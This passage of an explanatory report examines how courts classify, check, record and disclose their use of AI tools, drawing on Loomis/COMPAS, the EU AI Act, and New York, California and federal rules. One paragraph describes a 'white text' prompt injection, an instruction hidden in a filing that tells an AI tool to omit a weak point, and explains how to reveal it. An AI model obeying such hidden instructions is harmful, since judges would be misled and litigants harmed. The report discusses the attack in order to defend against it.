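Studies of whole groups can partly make up for this, but those before the court had mixed results. New York had found COMPAS's predictions of reoffending satisfactory. A 2007 California study could not recommend COMPAS for individuals, while a later one found it reliable even though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. Wisconsin had not finished a study of its own population.

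All seven justices upheld the sentence, but they restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether the court can safely supervise someone in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about race.

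Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Abrahamson also thought the court was wrong to refuse to let Northpointe file a brief about it.

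The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thus left the tool opaque and tried to limit its influence. It's hard to tell whether such limits work. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. That may well be true, but people aren't good at judging how much a number influenced them. The warnings may not help much, since the disclaimer tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

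### The four risk levels in American guidance

Most court tools fall somewhere between COMPAS and a spellchecker. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a joint project of the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, has divided this range into four levels. The table follows the consortium's *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (August 2025).

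| Risk level | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Spellcheck, meeting summaries, first drafts of emails, retrieving data from routine filings for internal use | Human-on-the-loop |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, transcribing a recording, help with routine procedural filings | Human-in-the-loop |
| High | Drafting a substantive brief or opinion, predicting reoffending for bail or sentencing | Human-in-the-loop, with a person making the final legal decision |
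| Unacceptable | Automating final decisions on imprisonment, family relations or housing; assessing a witness's credibility | None is sufficient, so courts should not use AI for this |

A human-on-the-loop monitors the tool's work in general without reviewing every output, while a human-in-the-loop reviews each output and corrects it if necessary before anyone uses it. If a tool sorts 400 filings a day and puts eight of them in the wrong queue, checking every filing for two minutes takes more than 13 hours, which is more than one clerk can do in a day. A supervisor who checks 20 filings at random needs only 40 minutes, but has about a one in three chance of seeing any of the eight errors that day. After a few weeks she will have a fair idea of how often the tool goes wrong, but nearly all the misplaced filings will still be in the wrong queue unless someone else has noticed them. Human-on-the-loop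 oversight is therefore reasonable only if a delay in correcting mistakes is acceptable.

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts does not assign a risk level to some common tasks. It lists meeting summaries as minimal risk and initial case summaries from research tools as moderate risk, but it does not mention a summary of a 300-page filing. Such a summary fits the consortium's description of moderate risk because it directly informs professional work and has to be factually accurate. If it is moderate risk, the clerk has to review each such summary.

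The levels can also change quickly. In February, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) put opinion drafting under moderate risk, alongside legal research. In August, the consortium moved it to high risk because of its direct impact on precedent and individual rights. Both versions require a human-in-the-loop, so the judge's duty to review the draft hardly changed. The August version adds requirements for the tool itself, including training on the jurisdiction's statutes, procedural rules and local practices. A court that copied the February list into its policy now has a more lenient rule for opinion drafting than the consortium recommends.

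The consortium also counts a use as unacceptable if even an initial draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". This fits awkwardly with the high-risk level, which allows a judge to use a drafted opinion after careful review. Almost any draft could influence a judge in this way, and a judge can't report an influence she isn't aware of. The consortium doesn't explain how a court should tell which drafts are unacceptable.

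Opacity makes it harder to sort tools into decision-making and low-risk administrative ones. The consortium expects people who assess a tool's risk to understand either how the tool works or an evaluation of it by an independent, trusted source. In practice, a court assessing a language model needs the evaluation.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. Point 8 of the annex covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, distinguishes these systems from those used for purely ancillary administrative activities that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication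 between staff.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain many examples from courts. They classify a system that drafts judgments or picks out precedents by analysing the facts of a case as high-risk, but not one that transcribes hearings, because its only purpose is to make a record. The Commission accepts that the transcript may become evidence and that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights, but it does not think this changes the tool's purpose. It might reach a different conclusion if the system also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments.

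A system whose use falls under point 8 may still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. For example, a system that labels new claims as contract or inheritance cases is exempt. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses the exemption unless it makes only technical checks. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability.

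The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exception. The Commission tells providers to interpret the exceptions narrowly, but a court should not treat a vendor's "not high-risk" label as an independent assessment. A vendor also cannot get an exemption simply by requiring a person to review the output, so a tool is not low-risk just because a clerk checks everything it produces. Both the European and the American schemes treat human review as a response to the risk, not as proof that the risk is small.

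#### What high-risk status adds

Three articles of the Act deal directly with opacity. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. Article 86 lets a person ask the body using the system to explain a decision based on its output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

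COMPAS would probably be high-risk in a European criminal court. The law enforcement section of Annex III has a separate entry for assessing whether someone will reoffend, and the Commission counts courts acting in criminal matters as law enforcement authorities too. A defendant in Loomis's position could then ask what part the score had played in his sentence. But Article 86 doesn't entitle him to the tool's weights, and the court could describe the score's role accurately even if nobody there could explain the score itself.

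These articles do not apply to a transcription tool outside the high-risk category. A court that wants to know the tool's error rate has to get it from the vendor or measure it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An EU amending regulation, commonly known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act will cover a system already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same article reports that it is unclear whether the delay applies to public authorities that operate high-risk systems. A court is probably such an authority, so it should get legal advice before relying on the later date.

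The Commission's examples are also provisional. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. The final version would not be binding either. The Commission acknowledges in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

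#### Where the two classifications differ

| Use | AI Policy Consortium, August 2025 | European Commission, draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment | High risk | High-risk |
| Transcribing a hearing | Moderate risk | Not high-risk |
| Answering the public's questions about procedure | Moderate to high risk | Not high-risk |
| Sorting new claims by type | Not listed | Exempt |
| Selecting key arguments from a transcript for a judge | Not listed | Possibly high-risk |

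The two bodies differ over transcription because the consortium weighs what an error could do and how easily someone could correct it, while the Commission asks what the provider intends the system to do. Purpose is easier to establish before anyone has used a tool, and it does not change with each new test result, but a tool with a harmless purpose can still do harm. The Commission exempts software that improves the style of a judgment without changing its content. In an April 2026 opinion piece for the Deccan Herald, two Indian researchers cite studies in which language models lost some of the substance or meaning of a text when they improved it. Such a tool could change "may" to "must" in an order and impose an obligation the judge did not intend.

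The same researchers argue that the risk of a permitted use depends on the tool, the type of litigant, the type of case and the stage it has reached. This makes a fixed list of low-risk tasks hard to apply, even when the list is generally sensible.

### Administrative errors that affect a case

The four examples below are invented, but each involves an ordinary administrative task and an error that could plausibly happen.

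#### A rejected filing

A woman without a lawyer files a notice of appeal on Friday afternoon, the last day she can. Her signature is faint on the scan, so the court's filing checker doesn't detect it and automatically rejects the notice. She sees the rejection on Monday and files again, three days late.

The European Commission would probably treat this checker as low-risk, because flagging incomplete forms and returning them for correction is one of its examples of a narrow procedural task. The error is also easy to verify, since the signature is on the scan. But she finds the error only after the deadline, and she may lose her appeal as a result.

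Wrongly accepting a filing would matter much less than wrongly rejecting one. If the checker accepted an unsigned notice, a clerk or the opposing lawyer could point this out later. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 filings a year, and 5% of filings arrive on their last day. About five of the 100 wrong rejections would then leave no time to refile. A court could prevent most of the harm by having a person confirm each rejection the same day, or by keeping the original filing date when a rejection was wrong.

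#### A transcript used on appeal

If a witness says "I did not see him sign" and the transcription tool leaves out "not", the sentence is still grammatical and plausible. Everyone in the courtroom heard the right words, but the appeal judges weren't there and may not notice the error when they read the transcript.

Checking the line against the recording can take seconds, but someone has to suspect that line first. The witness would recognise the mistake immediately but may never see the transcript, and the lawyer who questioned her may no longer be on the case. If the court has deleted the recording, there may be nothing left to check against. The consortium's requirement to review each transcript would help only if the reviewer listens to the recording, since nothing in the text looks wrong.

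#### A summary that frames what the judge reads

A judge reads a two-page summary before opening a long filing. The summary gives the defendant's counterclaim four paragraphs and the claimant's argument about a missed time limit one sentence. A clerk who checks every statement against the filing will find that each one is accurate, but the judge may still read the filing as a dispute about the counterclaim.

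If the same summary only helps a clerk to enter the case in the docket, the imbalance hardly matters. If it goes to the judge, the same software and text begin to inform a ruling, and the tool comes close to being a decision-making tool. The Commission tries to separate organising material from evaluating it. In its view, a system that builds a chronology from the evidence is not high-risk, but one that identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them probably is. But building a chronology also involves selection, and a timeline that omits a letter agreeing to a later deadline can mislead a judge as much as a summary can.

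One remedy is for the judge to read the main arguments in the filing before reading the summary. Another is to send the summary to both sides, who know the case better than the clerk does and each have a reason to complain if it underplays their argument.

#### A schedule that delays some cases

A court uses a trained model to predict how long hearings will take and schedule them. Hearings with an interpreter usually take longer, so they are harder to fit into the calendar and the tool keeps pushing them back. After a year, cases with an interpreter wait 95 days on average, while similar cases without one wait 60.

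Each hearing date looks normal, so a mother waiting for a child support order cannot know that other families are waiting five weeks less, and neither can the clerk who sends her the date. Only a comparison across many cases will reveal the pattern. The Commission treats assigning cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holiday schedule as ancillary, and this tool does not seem very different.

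If a person had written a rule that put short hearings first, a supervisor could read it, see how it would affect cases with interpreters, and change it. With an opaque model, the court has to discover the effect from its own waiting times. It can then correct the schedule for future cases, but this doesn't help the families who have already waited the extra five weeks.

### When errors can be found and undone

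A court administrator could fairly reply that clerks have always misfiled papers and mistyped dates, and that courts have ways to correct such mistakes. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts takes a similar view of moderate-risk uses, where it says errors may cause delays or minor inaccuracies but are "typically discoverable and rectifiable through diligent human engagement".

For most administrative work this seems right. Staff can usually check the output against a document, a recording or a ledger. Several people handle the same file, and the parties have an interest in pointing out mistakes. If a notice misspells a lawyer's name, the lawyer phones and a clerk corrects it. Reviewing every such notice as carefully as a risk score would waste a lot of staff time.

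But the reply works only if someone finds the error while the court can still correct it. Often the only people who see the output cannot recognise the error, as when the witness who could spot it never sees the transcript. A reviewer may also have the source at hand but not open it, like most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. And if an error shows up only when many cases are compared, carefully reviewing each case won't reveal it.

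Some errors also cause permanent harm even when they are obvious. Suppose a redaction tool misses the home address of a protected witness and the court publishes the document online. A clerk may notice within the hour and take it down, but cannot know who has already copied it. The EU lists anonymising documents as an ancillary activity, but the consortium warns that information such as a police informant's identity can make a use of AI unacceptable.

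Software can repeat the same mistake many times. A filing checker that cannot detect faint signatures will reject every notice that has one, whereas a tired clerk may overlook just one. The repetition also makes the error easier to find. A court that records rejections and the reasons for them could notice the pattern within weeks. Without such a record, the pattern may go unnoticed because each filer sees only their own rejection.

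An administrative error can also affect a decision. Suppose an AI tool copies facts from old police records into the COMPAS questionnaire and enters twelve arrests instead of two. Copying is clerical work, but the mistake could raise the score that a judge sees. The defendant can catch it by comparing the number with his record, so he should get the completed questionnaire as well as the score. The Commission assesses connected tools together. If their joint output materially influences an individual decision, a component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption.

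The Action Committee suggests more human oversight for tools not developed specifically for courts, and for court-developed tools in their early stages. This advice sensibly accounts for how likely errors are, but less for their consequences. For example, a redaction tool built for courts and used for five years may miss very few addresses, but the court can't undo the disclosure if it publishes one.

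### Questions to ask about any use

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts advises courts to ask who will be harmed if things go wrong, and at what potential cost. Staff can make this more specific for a particular task:

- Who would an error affect, including people who never see the output?
- Could someone see the error in the output itself, or only by comparing it with a source or with many other cases?
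- Who is in a position to notice it, and would that person have the source and a reason to look?
- What could happen before they notice, and could the court undo it?

The Commission lists searching for delivery addresses and dispatching documents as ancillary activities. If a tool that looks up addresses and sends out summonses uses an old address, the defendant does not know that she has been sued. The summons looks correct, so a clerk who rereads it will not notice the error. The person now living at the address could return the envelope but may throw it away. The court may then enter judgment against the defendant because she did not appear, and she may first hear of the case when her employer starts deducting money from her wages. A court might be able to set the judgment aside, but by then she may have missed a rent payment.

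These answers also suggest that the clerk doesn't have to check every envelope before mailing it, because most defendants who receive a summons will respond, and a response shows that the address worked. If a defendant does not respond, a person should compare the address with the claim form and any more recent records before the court enters judgment.

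## What court rules ask staff to check, record and disclose

Two of the main American rules on AI, those in New York and California, require staff to check only the output of generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or sound. They would not cover a tool that looks up an address, because it only retrieves existing information, so whether a clerk has to compare that address with the claim form depends on her court's own procedures. The rules probably don't cover a filing checker that rejects a faintly signed notice either. A court that wants a person to confirm each rejection has to write that into its procedures.

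The rules do cover summaries, letters and draft orders, but they differ in how much checking they require.

### Who has to check, and what

New York's court system published an interim AI policy in October 2025 with the announcement *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025). The policy binds every judge and employee, even when they do court work on their own devices. Anyone who produces content with a generative tool must review it thoroughly, revise it so that it is accurate, appropriate and free of unfair bias, and confirm independently that it contains nothing fabricated. Anyone who summarizes a document with AI must check the summary against the original if colleagues will rely on it or the court will release it to the public.

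The same policy describes summarising as possibly one of AI's most valuable uses, because a tool can give an overview of material that would take an enormous amount of time to read. These two passages are hard to reconcile, because a clerk who checks her two-page summary against all 300 pages of a filing still has to read the whole filing. It is unclear from the policy whether checking the dates and names would be enough.

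California lets each court write its own policy on generative AI, but Rule 10.430 sets the minimum content. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. Court staff, including contractors and volunteers, must take "reasonable steps" to verify that AI material is accurate and to correct errors in whatever they use. Judges must do the same in work other than deciding cases. When they decide cases, a separate standard advises them to take these steps, including for material that others prepared for them. If a clerk gives a judge an AI summary for use in deciding a case, the clerk must therefore take reasonable steps to check it, and the judge is advised to do so too.

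The federal courts have only recommendations so far. Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), described them in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned Judges Neals and Wingate about orders they had withdrawn. The courts' AI task force sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The guidance recommends that users review and independently verify all AI-generated content. It also reminds both users and those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the work.

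The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set out its approach on 9 October 2026 in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output before using it in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The statement complements the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). That guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff, according to the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

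Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* notes that the new warnings in the 2025 guidance include one about "white text". Someone can type an instruction into a document in white on a white page, for example telling any AI tool to leave out a weak point. A clerk who compares an AI summary with a printed copy of the document won't see the instruction, but could find it by selecting all the text in the electronic file and changing its colour to black.

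HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which administers the courts in England and Wales, has its own AI principles. It is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and wants its AI to be "reliable, secure, explainable" (HMCTS, 2026). If "explainable" means that staff can get a true account of why a summary omits an exhibit, no current language model qualifies. HMCTS may mean something more modest, such as being able to explain what the tool is for and how the service tested it.

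The table compares the American documents, including the February 2025 guide from the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, which is advisory.

| | Who checks | What they check | What they record | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Anyone who produces content with generative AI | Accuracy, bias and fabrication; summaries for others, against the original | No duty in the policy | No duty in the policy |
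| California | Court staff and judges | Accuracy and harmful content, by "reasonable steps" | No duty in the rule | Works for the public that consist entirely of AI output |
| Federal courts (recommendations) | Every user | All AI-generated content | Conrad's letter mentions no duty | Users consider whether to disclose, and to whom |
| Consortium guide (advice) | Every user | All AI-generated content | When and how they use AI, above all for high-risk uses | Users consider whether, when and how to tell the parties |

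The checking duties in all four documents focus on accuracy, and none mentions omissions. A summary can leave out Exhibit K and still be accurate in every sentence. A local rule of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California is stricter with people who file documents there. Anyone who uses generative AI for material submitted to the court must review it for accuracy and completeness. Courts could easily add completeness to their own policies, but clerks would still need a way to check for it.

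### Safe tools and suitable tools

New York court staff may use only the generative AI products that the court system's technology division has approved. Approval means that a product is technologically safe, not necessarily that it suits a particular task. Any judge or supervisor may forbid the people they supervise to use an approved product for a given task.

The two judgements need different evidence. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is on the list, and the court system hosts it in its own Microsoft environment. A technician can find out where the data goes by reading the contract and inspecting the settings. But to find out whether Copilot Chat tends to drop exhibits from long affidavits, someone would have to try it on affidavits and read the results.

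The first list, from October 2025, also included the free version of ChatGPT. But the policy says that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal writing and research, and it forbids users to upload any filed document to a tool that does not run on a private model. A clerk could therefore use ChatGPT, an approved product, to draft a job description but not to summarise a filing. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the court system had taken ChatGPT off the list and blocked it on court devices. Gerald Lebovits is a justice of the New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court.

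The list describes each product and gives its hosting and availability, but has no column for suitable tasks. The policy also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether a product suits a task. Unless a supervisor intervenes, the clerk makes that decision, and the clerk probably has the least evidence about how the tool performs.

Other court systems deal with this more directly. The federal guidance encourages courts to consider specifying which tasks staff may use each locally approved tool for. In England and Wales, a central steering group must assess new uses as well as new products before they can go ahead, Scottish Legal News reports in *England*. So if the group approved a summariser for internal correspondence, a court would presumably need a new assessment to use it on witness statements.

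### Keeping records

New York's policy has no clause on keeping prompts, the instructions that users type into a tool, but Lebovits advises judges to treat their prompts as institutional records rather than private notes. Microsoft states that it logs and retains enterprise accounts' prompts and responses and makes them available for audit and eDiscovery, the search of electronic records in litigation. Court administrators may therefore be able to retrieve them for a disciplinary case or a lawsuit. Williams cites Lebovits but makes a stronger claim, that the court system retains prompts as institutional records. Lebovits attributes the retention to the product's terms, so it could change if the court system bought a different product.

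Such a log would show that a clerk asked for a summary of an affidavit and what the tool produced. It would not show whether she then opened the affidavit. To prove that, she needs a note of her own. For the 40-page affidavit with the wrong payment date and the missing Exhibit K, the note might read:

> On 12 June, I used Copilot Chat to produce a one-page summary of an affidavit. I compared all ten dates with the affidavit and corrected one from 3 June to 3 July. I also compared the exhibit list with the summary, opened six exhibits and added Exhibit K to the summary. This took 36 minutes.

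Each note takes about a minute to write. If a party later complains that the summary was misleading, the court can see what the clerk checked. After fifty notes, a supervisor would also know how often staff find wrong dates and in which kinds of document. The notes would leave out errors that nobody found, so they would make the tool look better than it is.

Keeping records also creates a risk, because a prompt may contain a witness's address or sealed information, which the court must protect for as long as it keeps the log. A court should set a retention period for prompts before anyone asks for them.

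### The consortium's checklist

The guide from the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts ends with a self-assessment of 33 yes-or-no questions for people who use AI in court work. The questions fall into seven groups, including training, data security, and accuracy and verification. The consortium suggests repeating the assessment after 30 days and then every quarter. In each group, answering yes to every question counts as "excellent compliance", one or two noes mean the area needs attention, and three or more mean it needs significant improvements.

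Some of the questions take a lot of work to answer "yes" honestly, although anyone can tick the box in a second. This applies, for example, to a clerk who regularly summarises filings with AI.

*Do I have a systematic process for fact-checking AI-generated content?* She can say yes if she makes the same checks every time and could write them down for a colleague. For example, she might check every date, name and amount in the summary against the filing, then compare the filing's exhibit list with the summary. Looking up only what seems odd is not a systematic process, because a wrong date rarely seems odd.

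*Do I verify all legal citations and references provided by AI?* "All" means she can't check only a sample. For each case, she has to find the judgment in a law report or a database of real judgments and read enough to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. She can't ask the tool whether the case exists, because in *Mavundla* ChatGPT confirmed a case that the judge could not find anywhere. In an administrative summary, most references are page numbers, so she has to open those pages.

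Taken literally, nobody who uses a language model can answer yes to the question "Can I identify the source materials that inform AI-generated content?", because the model's training data influences every sentence along with the filing. It would be more useful to ask whether staff can point to the page that supports each statement. They should delete any statement for which they can't find one.

Another question on the checklist is whether she personally checks everything that AI generates before it goes into any court work. This conflicts with the guide's advice on risk, under which minimal-risk uses, such as retrieving data from routine filings, require only a human-on-the-loop. A supervisor who checks only a sample of the case numbers a tool extracts is following that advice, but she has to answer no to the checklist question.

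Two questions concern record-keeping, namely whether she documents when and how she uses AI, and whether she can demonstrate the role it played in any particular task or decision. To demonstrate that six months later, she would need both the tool's original output and the version that went into the file. If she typed her corrections over the original, nobody can tell which sentences were hers. Under the guide, she would also cite AI like any other source, with the version and the prompt.

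The group on bias includes a question about whether the user compares AI output across similar cases. These comparisons could catch errors that no single review would reveal, such as a scheduling tool repeatedly delaying hearings with interpreters. But one clerk rarely sees enough similar cases to notice the pattern, so a manager with access to the whole court's data should answer the question.

The scoring is too lenient on verification. The verification group has only three questions, so a clerk gets the lowest rating only if she answers no to all of them. If she looks up case citations but has no process for checking facts and can't trace statements to their sources, she is rated "areas need attention". Someone whose only failing under training is not having documented it gets the same rating. The form also relies on people to assess themselves, and a careful clerk and one who barely looks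 for errors may both believe that they review everything.

### Telling the parties

California requires a court to label a work only if the court provides it to the public and the final version consists entirely of generative AI output. The label must describe how the court used AI and name the system. If a clerk rewrites one sentence of an AI-drafted notice, the court no longer seems to have to label it, because the notice isn't entirely AI output. Internal summaries don't need a label because the public doesn't receive them.

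#### The Learned Hand pilots

Two California courts are testing Learned Hand, the tool that condenses motions and drafts tentative rulings, under policies with this narrow duty. The news organisation CalMatters obtained documents about both pilots. The Riverside court has a $10,000 agreement, and its civil and probate attorneys mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. The Los Angeles court has a contract worth roughly $314,000 that includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The contract allows the court to use it on motions to suppress evidence and motions from people already convicted.

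Suppose an attorney at the Riverside court drafts a memo with the tool, corrects two citations and gives the memo to a judge, who writes an order in her own words. The parties receive only the order, and the court's policy doesn't require anyone to tell them that the judge worked from an AI-drafted memo.

CalMatters asked whether plaintiffs know that the courts are testing the tool on their cases, and both courts refused to say. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said that the court is months if not years away from implementing such a tool, and that it runs its tests on motions that judges have already decided. If so, the tests can't affect those rulings, and the case for notifying the parties is weak. But the contract permits tests on live cases too. CalMatters does not report that any litigant was harmed or that the Los Angeles court has tested the tool on a live case.

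Outsiders can't judge the tool's quality either. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters wrote about it. Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe enough for criminal and family cases. A litigant who found out about the pilot would therefore still learn little about the risk to her own case.

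#### For and against disclosure

Learned Hand is a borderline administrative tool, but courts face the same choice with a summariser or a transcription tool. A party who knows that AI summarised her filing can ask to see the summary and point out that Exhibit K is missing. This argument supports giving her the summary itself, since only telling her that the court used AI gives her nothing to check.

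A lawyer might also want to know what analysis the judge has read so that she can address it at the hearing. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously, worried that courts would use the tool's output as a reference point and get stuck on its initial analysis.

Courts also require more disclosure from people who file documents than from their own staff. The Santa Clara County Superior Court requires anyone who files ex parte material (for a request made without the usual notice to the other side) to disclose any AI-produced text, recordings or images in it. According to Lebovits, Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn requires anyone filing a motion to state whether its author used generative AI, which tool, and which portions it affected. New York's policy does not require court staff to make such disclosures.

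Lebovits opposes blanket disclosure for lawyers, and much of his reasoning also applies to staff. A lawyer who signs a document is already responsible for its accuracy, whether or not she used AI. Disclosure rules are also hard to limit, and he asks whether lawyers would have to report Grammarly or Word's spellchecker. Vendors increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so people may not know they have used it, and a clerk could break a disclosure rule by accepting her email program's suggested reply.

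If courts put a notice on everything they used an AI tool for, the notice would soon appear on nearly every document, and people would stop reading it. Some parties would also use it to dispute harmless uses. Courts may also withhold details for security reasons, as the D.C. Courts do when they decline to name the model behind their chatbot. The federal guidance recommends that users consider whether disclosure is consistent with confidentiality and protecting the integrity of the judiciary.

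Courts can tell parties about some uses of AI without disclosing every use. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, rejected a general duty to declare AI use in documents that parties prepare for court, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. But it wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. AI can influence a statement by affecting which material goes into it, even if a person writes every word.

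Courts could apply a similar test to their own work. A spellchecked letter would need no notice, but a summary that a judge reads before the filing would, because the tool determines what it includes. The parties should also get a copy of the summary. For everything else, the court could publish a list of its tools and what staff use them for. The consortium advises courts to keep detailed records of the tasks for which they use AI, so a court that follows this advice already has most of the list.

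### How much checking is enough

Williams, who works at the Appellate Division of New York's courts, argues that rules like these require verification without specifying how much, and that they substitute procedure for evidence. To decide how carefully to check, a person needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time but, by his account, not how serious the failures were or how easily a reviewer could detect them.

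Instead of this evidence, he finds training courses, written policies, review duties, specialists and small private pilots. An auditor can confirm that staff attended the course and signed the form, but this doesn't show that anyone caught the errors. He also thinks the wrong people are doing the testing. Legal aid organisations are supposed to establish their own error rates, and at least one New York judge has improvised reliability tests during a case.

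Williams's example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026. A law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams argues that this happened because the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. *Withers* may not support him very well, because checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two whatever the tool's error rate. The lawyer may have just ignored the policy.

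His criticism is more convincing for summaries. Suppose a New York clerk has one hour for the required check of a tool's summary of a 300-page filing against the original. She could look up the dates, go through the exhibits or read the last thirty pages. If tests had shown that the tool is good with dates but tends to omit exhibits near the end of long files, she would know how to spend the hour. Without such tests, she will probably look up the dates because that is easiest.

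#### Options when checking is expensive

Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification burdensome, and they apply fairly well to the clerk. The times below assume two minutes of reading per page, or ten hours for the whole filing.

- She can decline the task. A clerk rarely has this choice, but she can tell the judge that she won't have a reliable summary by Friday.
- She can do it without the tool, which means ten hours of reading and then the writing.
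- She can divide the task and use the tool only for parts where its performance is known and she can verify the output. It might list 60 dates with page references, which she could check in 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. She would write the account of the arguments herself, from the pages that contain them.
- She can use the tool for everything and verify all of it, which takes about ten hours again.
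- She can verify what she can, accept the risk that remains and sign.

Williams thinks lawyers' duties permit all of these, though some may leave the lawyer liable if something goes wrong. The duties do not permit a lawyer to rely on the tool without any verification or review.

How much the clerk is expected to check depends on the wording of her court's rule. California's rule asks for "reasonable steps", which seems to allow partial verification. The federal guidance recommends verifying all AI-generated content, which, taken literally, would mean ten hours of reading. Few busy offices will do that, and staff will probably check part of the summary without telling anyone which part. It would be more honest to add a line such as "I compared the dates and amounts with the filing but did not open the exhibits", so that the judge knows what still needs attention. None of these American documents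 requires such a line.

Checking takes much less work when the reviewer already knows the answer. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that it did a task he was about to do himself, and that he could recognise an acceptable answer. A clerk who asks for a summary of a filing she hasn't read can't check it against what she already knows.

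#### Proportionate review and local pilots

Even a court administrator who agrees with most of this has filings to process this week. Nobody is about to publish error rates for her court's summaries, and she can't stop work to wait for them.

Judges have long relied on law clerks and interns for first drafts without waiting for published error rates, though Lebovits points out that those writers sometimes err. Probably nobody measured how often they left out an exhibit, but supervisors read more closely when the document was important or the writer was new. In an ethics opinion that Williams quotes, the American Bar Association similarly says that how much lawyers should verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. The comparison with people is imperfect, since a supervisor can question an intern about her draft and learn her habits, but it shows that careful people can work without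 published error rates.

Local pilots can supply some of the missing evidence if they measure the right things. More than 200 New York judges and employees completed a pilot of Copilot Chat, and a committee is monitoring their feedback, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Users can say whether they find a tool useful or confusing, but they can't report omissions they didn't notice. The pilots in England and Wales also assessed how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed, Scottish Legal News reports, which is much closer to what Williams wants.

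He objects that pilots are small, differ from place to place and go out of date, and that nobody shares the results. A central body can solve part of this, though any result will still go out of date when the vendor changes the model. The steering group in England and Wales is the only route for piloting and deploying AI tools in the judiciary, so it can compare results and stop courts from repeating each other's tests. The American federal task force is considering a website where courts could share how they use AI.

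Williams's criticism is also stronger for some tools than for others. Generated text is harder to measure than document review before a trial, and he adds that a single fabricated citation can matter more than an error rate. But much administrative work is closer to document review. If a tool sorts 10,000 filings a year, a clerk can label a few hundred herself and count how often the tool disagrees with her. A court has little excuse for relying on training and sign-off sheets for that tool, since it could measure the tool's error rate within weeks.

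Summaries take far more work to test. If staff read twenty 300-page filings in full and compared each with its AI summary, the reading alone would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. The court would then have a rough idea of what one version of one tool leaves out of one kind of filing.

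## Testing a tool before staff rely on it

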